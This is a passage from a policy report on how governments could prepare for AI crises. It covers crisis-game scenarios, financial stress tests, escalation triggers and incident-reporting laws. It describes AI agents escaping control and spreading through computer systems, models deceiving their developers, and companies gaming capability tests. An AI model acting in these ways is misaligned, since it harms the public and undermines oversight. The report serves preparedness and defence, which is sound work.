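| Order a developer to withdraw a model or update | E 1, X 2 | Not applicable | E 3, X 2 | 1 of 3 |

Convening people helps somewhat in all three scenarios and harms nobody, so all three count. Disconnecting servers is the best response to the escape. It would also slow the criminals in the attack, but if they had rented space on machines that hospitals also use, patients with no connection to the banks would suffer. X would then rise to 3, and the attack would no longer count for disconnection. An order to withdraw a model works very well against the faulty update, but it comes too late for a copy that has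 already left the developer, and nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

A regulator with money for only one of the three would choose to convene people under this rule. If the rule counted only decisive measures, with E = 3 and X ≤ 2, convening people would fall to 0 of 3, while each of the two orders would still have 1 of 3. Both results are correct, because a meeting helps in every crisis but does not end any of them.

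By applying the deployable gate to the matrix, the raters can list the powers and staff the regulator needs. For an example close to the escape scenario, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking who would detect the model today, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. If disconnection fails the gate, the regulator needs the legal power beforehand, because Parliament cannot pass a law within hours. It also needs an up-to-date list of data centres, an engineer who can identify the right servers, and a senior official who can sign the order at any hour. An order to withdraw a model requires similar preparation, plus an arrangement with the home country of any foreign developer.

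The first capability needs much less. A lead agency, a deputy, a rota and a contact list tested every month would cover most of it. A regulator could probably arrange all of these this year under its existing powers.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried out their method in the summer of 2026. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves, without a panel of outside experts.

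Two coordination measures, mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every decision rule, including rules for governments that mainly fear side effects. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, where containing a deployed model ranked first. It qualified in 32 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4 per cent for mobilising institutions. The invented matrix above has the same pattern.

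If the result held up in a full study, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two steps that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships the government already has with AI developers, their large customers and foreign regulators. Officials had to build such networks while responding to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic.

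The raters also judged that governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The shortfall was largest for loss of control (62 per cent) and smallest for cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could do part of the work.

Loss of control also looked difficult because some of these scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, whereas biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities may effectively have nothing. If a response needed 12 capabilities and each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 54 per cent of the time.

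This would be bad news for a regulator that hoped to improve gradually by adding one power each year, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure depends on which 13 capabilities the team rated, and the proportion could be much lower among the other 52. Two colleagues rated each capability, and they share a method and probably many assumptions, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether other experts would agree. Nobody has responded to a crisis like these, so a rater who calls a measure necessary is making an informed guess.

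Coordination's rating may also be inflated because raters assume that the capabilities needed later in the response already exist. A coordinating body passes most of its work on to others, so raters are assuming that somebody has the power to contain the model. A country that set up only an excellent coordination unit would be much less well prepared than the ranking suggests.

Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat their specific ranking as tentative, and a regulator should do the same. It can still use the pilot's method, which is manageable for a small team. The full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each with up to five judgements, which is too many for most regulators. But a financial supervisor could begin with eight scenarios and ten capabilities from its own field, or 80 combinations, which might take a small group a few days.

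The paper maps only what a government would need. Finding out what a particular country already has requires a separate audit, and the results will vary a lot between countries. For example, a country can cut off computing power far more easily if the data centres are within its borders.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND has been running games since the spring of 2025 to find out what American decision-makers would lack in an AI crisis. Each game takes only two hours and 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. A facilitator leads them through a crisis in two stages while someone takes notes.

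*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. A huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second stage, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking control of factories.

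In every run, the players argued about who was responsible, because the possible answers called for opposite measures. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI was to blame. Players therefore asked for a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI system within days and trace where it came from. They were unsure how the government would staff it, since most of the experts work for AI companies.

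They also identified measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without switching everything off, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and who made them, and many of the manufacturers are abroad.

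RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers a second set of games, which dealt with the economy. It draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining schemes and unemployment insurance could respond. Many also worried that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight. Its recommendations include emergency spending measures that lawmakers authorise in advance, and government staff who can evaluate frontier AI without relying on the developers' own reports. Another RAND study draws on 26 games with five scenarios. One of those scenarios also appears in the economic set, so the two studies may share some games.

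The games, though numerous, provide weak evidence about which measures would work, mainly because players never find out whether their decisions were good. The second stage follows a prepared script, so a brilliant decision in the first stage leads to much the same crisis as a terrible one. Players can also ask for a new capability without giving up another programme to pay for it.

What players ask for also depends heavily on the scenario. After the cyberattack, they wanted cyber analysts and backup systems. In the games about a biological threat described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning. The players' own beliefs matter as well. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that people who expected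 the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

The four cyberattack games had 50 players in total, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI policy, so the players may take such scenarios more seriously than the officials who would be in charge.

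Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and say that many more runs of the game are needed before they can judge which policies are best. They plan to repeat it with players who already have some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, to see whether these help. That would be a better test, though a scripted crisis still cannot show that a shutdown order would work on a real network.

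Games are useful for exposing what officials don't know. When people who have held senior government posts cannot say whether a targeted shutdown is possible, that is good evidence that the government has no usable plan for one. A regulator can run the same kind of game in an afternoon, but the players should be its own duty staff, and they should use only the powers it legally has. If somebody proposes to disconnect a data centre, the facilitator can ask which section of which act permits it.

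### AI stress tests in finance

Financial regulators have gone further than most in testing firms against imagined disasters. In a stress test, a regulator gives banks or other firms a severe but plausible scenario, and the firms work out how it would affect them. The firms use their own business data, so the results are usually more informative than a tabletop discussion.

In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by automated systems, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported. The committee accused the financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), followed an inquiry of almost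 a year that received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting, but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI, particularly because its future path is so uncertain. She promised to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests and to make the Bank's broader stress tests cover a wide range of AI outcomes, but she did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might all sell at once and make a crash worse.

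Breeden had some grounds for caution. On the evidence available in April, financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although she warned that the risks could grow rapidly. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, and firms could use these in their own tests.

Cyber risk soon became more urgent. In May, a joint statement by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned that frontier models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. In July, the Bank launched a forum where regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). On 26 November, the Bank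 of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups.

Business Quarter reports that the Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore their services. In a separate exercise in December 2026, the financial authorities are due to rehearse how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. In October, an industry group had simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

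Earlier tests of this type have led to changes. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test in which the Bank asked firms to model a fault that corrupted the data in a retail payments system. One finding was that firms should prepare other ways to make payments and ways to reduce the harm, such as giving customers credit. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee then revised its tolerance for disruption to payments. The 2024 test covered wholesale services, and firms learned that they needed to understand better what disconnecting from one another would involve. A regulator planning for a rogue AI agent would want to know this too, since disconnection may be the main defence.

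Participation is voluntary, however. The Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation, and firms outside its supervision can join only as observers and advisers. An AI developer might therefore help design a scenario about its own model failing without taking part in the test. The Treasury can bring AI and cloud providers under the financial regulators' oversight by designating them as critical third parties. In April 2026 it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

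The 2027 test will also cover only part of what the committee asked for. The committee was worried about market shocks, such as those caused by automated traders all reacting in the same way, but the Bank has scheduled a test of cyberattacks and service failures. The Bank might test markets through its system-wide exploratory scenario, which traces how trouble spreads between banks, insurers and investors. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. In October, AI was among the options for the next round, but the Bank had not decided, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

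These tests are also slow. The Bank launched its 2026 operational test in April and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable, the findings on frontier AI will appear in summer 2028, about two and a half years after the committee asked for them. AI models will have changed a lot by then. Regulators could also run short exercises every few months alongside the full test, based on what the newest models can do, and pass urgent findings to firms immediately.

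## What should trigger escalation, and how should the levels be set?

A regulator that has rehearsed its plans still has to decide when to use them. If it leaves that decision until a crisis, officials will argue about what the evidence means while companies and ministers with a lot to lose press them to wait. Setting a trigger in advance settles part of that argument. AI that speeds up its own development is an obvious candidate, but the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that nobody has agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

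### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts:

- The indicator is what officials track, such as the number of confirmed cases in which an AI agent breaks into a computer system without permission.
- The threshold is the value that counts, such as three cases in a month.
- The decision-maker is the person who declares that the indicator has reached the threshold. This person needs a deadline and a deputy.
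- The consequence is what happens next, such as a review or an order to a company.
- The exit rule determines when the level comes down again.

Even when everyone accepts a threshold, whether it has been crossed can depend on who decides. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, set itself a threshold of two years' worth of research progress in one year. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that a METR researcher who read the findings thought Anthropic had already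 crossed its threshold.

Both judgements could be right, since two months separate them. But outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A regulator that relies on such a threshold needs either a legal right to see the evidence or an evaluator outside the company's control that has seen it.

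Rules for lowering the alert level are unusually difficult to set for AI because a model that thousands of people have downloaded does not become less capable, unlike a flood, which recedes. If the level depended on capability alone, it would only go up, and staff would treat high alert as normal after a year or two. Regulators therefore need to be able to lower the level when defences catch up, for example once banks have repaired the flaws that a new model could exploit.

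### Triggers to review and triggers to act

A reassessment trigger only reopens the plan, while an action trigger sets off a measure chosen in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest one trigger for when AI completes software projects of several weeks, and another for when more than half of AI research is substantially automated. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

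The same RAND review warns against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. Their two positions are compatible because both of their examples trigger a reassessment rather than an automatic response.

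The historical argument is weaker than it looks, however, because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. The episode only shows what happens without a commitment. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite lesson, that developers should behave as if they had promised to pause. It lists conditions that somebody might have written in 2020 as grounds for a pause, such as AI that appears deceptive, and argues that models have now met or nearly met them all. But such conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, and a real list from 2020 would probably have included some that turned out to be harmless.

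Regulators need both automatic triggers and reviews because they must make some decisions faster than others. Wasil and colleagues want governments to define triggers that activate emergency plans, which makes sense when an AI agent is spreading between data centres and a review would take weeks. Deciding whether to double the technical staff is less urgent, and an automatic rule would be too crude for it.

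Even a reassessment trigger needs an exact definition, so a regulator that adopts RAND's 50 per cent trigger should say whether it is counting tasks, hours or the value of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI could therefore be close to 50 per cent or far from it, depending on which measure an official uses.

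### If-then commitments and signposts

AI companies have mostly used a form of action trigger called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these commitments a key part of companies' safety frameworks. They remain largely voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development.

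Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user could not extract this advice from the released version. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

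Nobody can test for that capability directly, since the test would involve making the weapon. Evaluators might instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or ask the model questions about biology. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends that protections take effect when tests suggest the capability is near. Evaluators also have to try hard to get the model's best performance, or they may miss an ability that somebody else later brings out with better prompts or tools.

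People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model nears the threshold. For a regulator in a country without a frontier developer, the main limitation is that the commitment binds somebody else. But the regulator can commit to actions of its own, such as convening other agencies within a day of a credible warning.

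Planners in other fields use the term signpost for an indicator that shows whether an assumption still holds. *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (Walker, Rahman and Cave, 2001) proposed listing the assumptions on which a plan depends, choosing signposts for each, and setting the value at which the plan must change. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, works this way. The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, and works backwards from the date when each defence would become inadequate. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

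For AI, a signpost might test the assumption that foreign developers will warn the regulator before they release a dangerous model. If one releases such a model without warning, the regulator knows which part of its plan to rewrite. It would have less time to respond than the Environment Agency had on the Thames, where the agency could move a deadline by 15 years and still have decades to build.

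### How likely must the danger be?

The cost-benefit test for preparations also works for triggers, with one refinement. Most precautions avert only a share, e, of the total loss, L. If the probability of the disaster is p, a measure that costs C is therefore worth taking when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose a precaution costs £50 million and would avert 25 per cent of a £20 billion loss, or £5 billion. The threshold probability of the loss for taking the precaution is £50 million ÷ £5 billion, or 1 per cent.

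Delay raises the probability threshold for acting. If officials wait until the precaution can avert only 5 per cent of the loss, the probability of that loss must be at least 5 per cent to justify spending the same £50 million. Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence improves faster than the precaution loses its effect.

The rule also implies that a good trigger may produce many false alarms. Suppose that the disaster has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening in any given year. An indicator goes off in 80 per cent of the years in which the disaster is coming and in 10 per cent of the others. When it goes off, the probability of disaster is

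(0.002 × 0.8) ÷ (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.1) ≈ 1.6 per cent

About 62 of every 63 alarms would be false, but the chance that an alarm is real is still above the 1 per cent threshold, so officials should act. Taking precautions after all 63 would cost about £3.2 billion, and the precaution taken after the real one would save £5 billion. With one such indicator, the regulator would have roughly one false alarm a decade, which seems tolerable. With ten, it might have one nearly every year, and people would begin to ignore the alarms.

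### How early must the trigger be?

A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months, compared with every seven months over a longer period.

If a response takes 12 months, the indicator will double four times at the faster rate before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be set at 1/2⁴, or one-sixteenth, of the level that officials consider dangerous. In general, for a response time T and a doubling time d, the trigger should be 2^(−T/d) times the danger level.

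| Time needed to respond | Trigger as a share of the danger level, if the indicator doubles every 3 months | The same, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 74% |
| 6 months | 25% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 9% |

Suppose officials would consider AI dangerous once it could complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, on its own. If they needed 12 months to respond, they should have set the trigger at 10 hours, which AI had already passed by February 2026. If the response required a new law and took two years, they should have set it at about 38 minutes, which AI passed around the start of 2025 on the same trend.

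The response time includes the time it takes to notice that the trigger has been reached. An evaluation by METR usually takes at least one or two weeks, and a regulator that checks the figures quarterly could add almost three months. At the faster rate, a three-month delay halves the trigger value again. Shortening the response is often easier than finding an earlier warning, and a legislature can do this by passing standby powers in advance.

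### What task length can and cannot show

METR's February figure of 12 hours is out of date, and nobody has a firm replacement. If the trend continued, the figure would have reached about 96 hours by November 2026, but METR said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. RAND's trigger of several weeks is therefore beyond what METR's mid-2026 tasks can reliably measure, and a regulator that waited for a reliable reading might never get one.

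METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software task that an AI agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, using more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve that predicts how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The result indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

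The people in the comparison know little about the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer might do in two hours. AI agents also do worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, whose results a computer can check. METR tests only some of the leading models and publishes results only for public ones, while the three internal models that Rodriguez describes were better than anything Anthropic had released, so a regulator using METR's figures will always be somewhat behind the latest capabilities.

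The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the task length doubles every three months, the warning time would be wrong by almost four months. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

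Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader criticism, arguing that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim, since its agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, eight months after METR's estimate of 12 hours. Naam's evidence is probably the better guide for a labour ministry, but METR's tasks may be closer to the real danger for a regulator concerned with hacking, because breaking into a system is often a well-defined task with an obvious test of success.

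Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect indicators together: AI's performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing power, and sensitive abilities such as hacking. Spending is among the more robust signals but is a weak measure of what a model can do, so it is better suited to triggering a reassessment than an emergency order.

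### Triggers for banks, reactors and epidemics

The American system of prompt corrective action is one of the clearest tests of binding triggers. In the 1980s, supervisors often allowed insolvent savings institutions to stay open, which made their eventual failure more expensive. Congress responded in 1991 by dividing banks into five categories according to their capital, which absorbs losses. As a bank falls through the categories, supervisors must impose tighter restrictions, such as limits on growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets or less, they must put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless they can justify another course.

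The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through corrective action because of falling capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

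The main fault was using capital as the indicator, because a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. Supervisors had often noticed the problems much earlier and had the discretion to act, but they acted inconsistently. The auditors recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers. They also heard that the system had made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. An AI regulator that acted only on confirmed damage would have the same problem and less time to correct it.

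American nuclear plants have much faster triggers. They use four emergency classes, which took their present form after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each plant lists the conditions for each class. If a reactor loses all its alternating-current power for 15 minutes, for example, the operators declare a site area emergency. They have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the evidence is available and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. They do not need the regulator's permission, and the senior person on duty can also declare one on judgement alone.

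In March 1990, a truck hit equipment in the electrical switchyard of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and one reactor lost power to its safety systems. The operators declared a site area emergency and lowered it to an alert after they restored power. They raised and lowered the emergency level within hours, as the system was meant to allow. The system's highest levels have had little testing because serious accidents at American plants are so rare. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier AI, and a plant has instruments that measure the danger directly. An AI regulator can most easily copy the deadlines and the authority of the person on duty.

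The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried both automatic and discretionary alarms. In June 2009, it moved to the top phase of its influenza scale, which measured how far the virus had spread but not how severe the illness was. That phase triggered some governments' vaccine contracts. The pandemic was milder than planners had feared, and several countries had large quantities of vaccine left over. In 2013, WHO separated its global phases from each country's decisions about its own risk.

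WHO's broader alarm is the public health emergency of international concern. A government must notify WHO of an event if it judges that the event meets at least two of four criteria: being serious, being unusual, being likely to spread abroad, or being likely to lead to restrictions on travel and trade. The director-general then takes advice from a committee and decides whether to declare an emergency. The accompanying recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

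WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. In its 2021 review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought WHO could have done so about a week earlier. The panel was more critical of the many governments that then waited to see how the disease would develop and lost the month of February. Unlike the 2009 alarm, which set off expensive measures using a poor indicator, the 2020 alarm used an adequate one but did not oblige any government to prepare.

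In June 2024, WHO's members amended the rules to add a higher level, the pandemic emergency. It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The change took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected it. It gives governments a clearer signal in the worst cases, but it does little to reduce delay at the start of an outbreak. Negotiators discussed adding an alert below the existing emergency but left it out of the final text.

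### Rules, discretion and gaming

These cases suggest using fixed rules when hesitation is the main danger and discretion when the indicator is unreliable. The choice also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A regulator can safely make a meeting or a staff rota change automatic, because a false alarm would waste only a few days' work. But someone should review the circumstances before the regulator disconnects a data centre that hospitals use.

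Giving officials discretion over the level is safer if the level rises automatically when they don't act within a fixed time after an indicator reaches its threshold. An official who wants to keep the level from rising has to give written reasons, which the legislature can examine later. Officials should also be free to raise the level before any threshold is reached, as nuclear operators can, since no list of conditions will cover every AI emergency.

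A regulator can require alarms from two independent indicators before taking expensive measures. In the earlier example, an alarm from one indicator raised the probability of disaster to 1.6 per cent. If a second indicator were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, alarms from both would raise the probability to about 11 per cent. However, both would go off in only 64 per cent of real cases, compared with 80 per cent for one. The gain would be smaller in practice because two AI tests often share the same weaknesses.

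Companies will also change their behaviour in response to the trigger. They currently want high scores, and Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking. If a high score brought legal duties, a company would have reason to want a low one, and could get it by testing less thoroughly or keeping its best model in-house. Regulators can make this harder by using unpublished tests, changing them regularly and penalising firms that withhold results. Reports from the victims of an incident are also useful because the developer does not control them.

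Governments have similar incentives. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism, and a minister who declares an AI emergency may upset investors. This is a good reason to give the decision on the lower levels to a named official instead of a minister.

### An illustrative ladder

The example escalation ladder below is for a regulator in a mid-sized country with no frontier developer. The thresholds and deadlines are invented, and each country would need to adapt them to its own laws.

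| Level | Goes up when | Who decides | What follows | Comes down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | This is the normal level | Head of monitoring | Quarterly check of indicators, monthly test of the contact list | Not applicable |
| 2. Heightened | Outside evaluators estimate that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading developer, or a main indicator exceeds what its test can measure | Head of monitoring, within five working days | Full scenario review within six weeks; staff draft the orders they would need at levels 3 and 4 | Preparations are complete and two quarterly checks find no further deterioration |
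| 3. Alert | An AI agent acts outside its operator's control on a system in the country, or a developer or foreign government gives a credible warning that one may | Duty director, within one hour | Lead agency convenes the others, staff work around the clock, and firms must preserve their records | 14 days have passed and the director has not renewed it in writing |
| 4. Emergency | Serious harm is under way or imminent, and the operator cannot stop the system | Chief executive, or a deputy after 30 minutes | The regulator uses its emergency powers and asks ministers for any others it needs | 72 hours have passed and the chief executive has not renewed it; the level then falls to 3 |

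Level 2 has a reassessment trigger, because the review may conclude that little needs to change. Level 3 has an action trigger, and if the duty director does not decide within the hour, the level rises automatically. Level 4 must be declared by a deadline, but the chief executive chooses which powers to use. The regulator can skip levels, so a sudden attack could take it straight from level 1 to level 4.

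The cost formula shows why each level requires stronger evidence than the last. With the same invented loss of £20 billion, if level 2 costs £5 million and averts 5 per cent of the loss, it is worth declaring once the probability reaches 0.5 per cent. If level 3 costs £50 million and averts 25 per cent, the threshold is 1 per cent. Level 4 might cost £1 billion in lost business and avert half the loss, which puts its threshold at 10 per cent.

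In December 2026, a regulator using this ladder would already be at level 2. METR's estimate for Anthropic meets one condition, and the 16-hour limit on METR's tests meets the other. A country whose systems the rogue agents reached in July would also have spent at least two weeks at level 3, if someone had reported the incident to the regulator.

The lead-time calculation sets a deadline for the regulator's work at level 2. If training a duty team and drafting the orders takes six months, AI could by then complete tasks four times as long as it could at the start. Work that would take two years, such as obtaining a new legal power to disconnect a data centre, has to start at level 1.

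## Would today's reporting rules and tests raise the alarm in time?

An escalation ladder works only if someone tells the duty director that an incident has occurred. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer often has the only record of what it did and little reason to publicise the failure. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have responded by requiring developers to report serious incidents.

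### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

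Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for general-purpose AI, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

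California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both require reports of a "critical safety incident". The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four kinds in New York:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
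- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
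| SB 53 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, and 24 hours to police or a safety agency if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The first date in the table is misleading because hardly any company can breach Article 73 yet, even though it has applied since August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal amendments to the AI Act. The Omnibus kept Article 73's start date but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed sections include the article that determines which systems are high-risk.

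Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will mostly stay exempt until their providers significantly change their design, so a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might never be subject to Article 73.

The Omnibus also changed who hears about an incident first. If one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office. The office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Dublin had a system that caused harm in Lisbon, the office would have to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one. The rule has exceptions, including AI that helps to run critical infrastructure.

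The dates for general-purpose models did not change. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until August 2026, a year after the duties began. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but it is not yet in force.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules of this kind would detect real incidents. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI law and on reporting systems in health, finance and other fields. Assessors apply them in order:

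1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the incident, as it often does for military AI?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave secure storage, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident have the same root cause as other recent ones? If so, the assessors judge them together.
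5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and was it at least 4 on a five-point scale of severity?
6. Spread: would containing the incident require several countries to coordinate?
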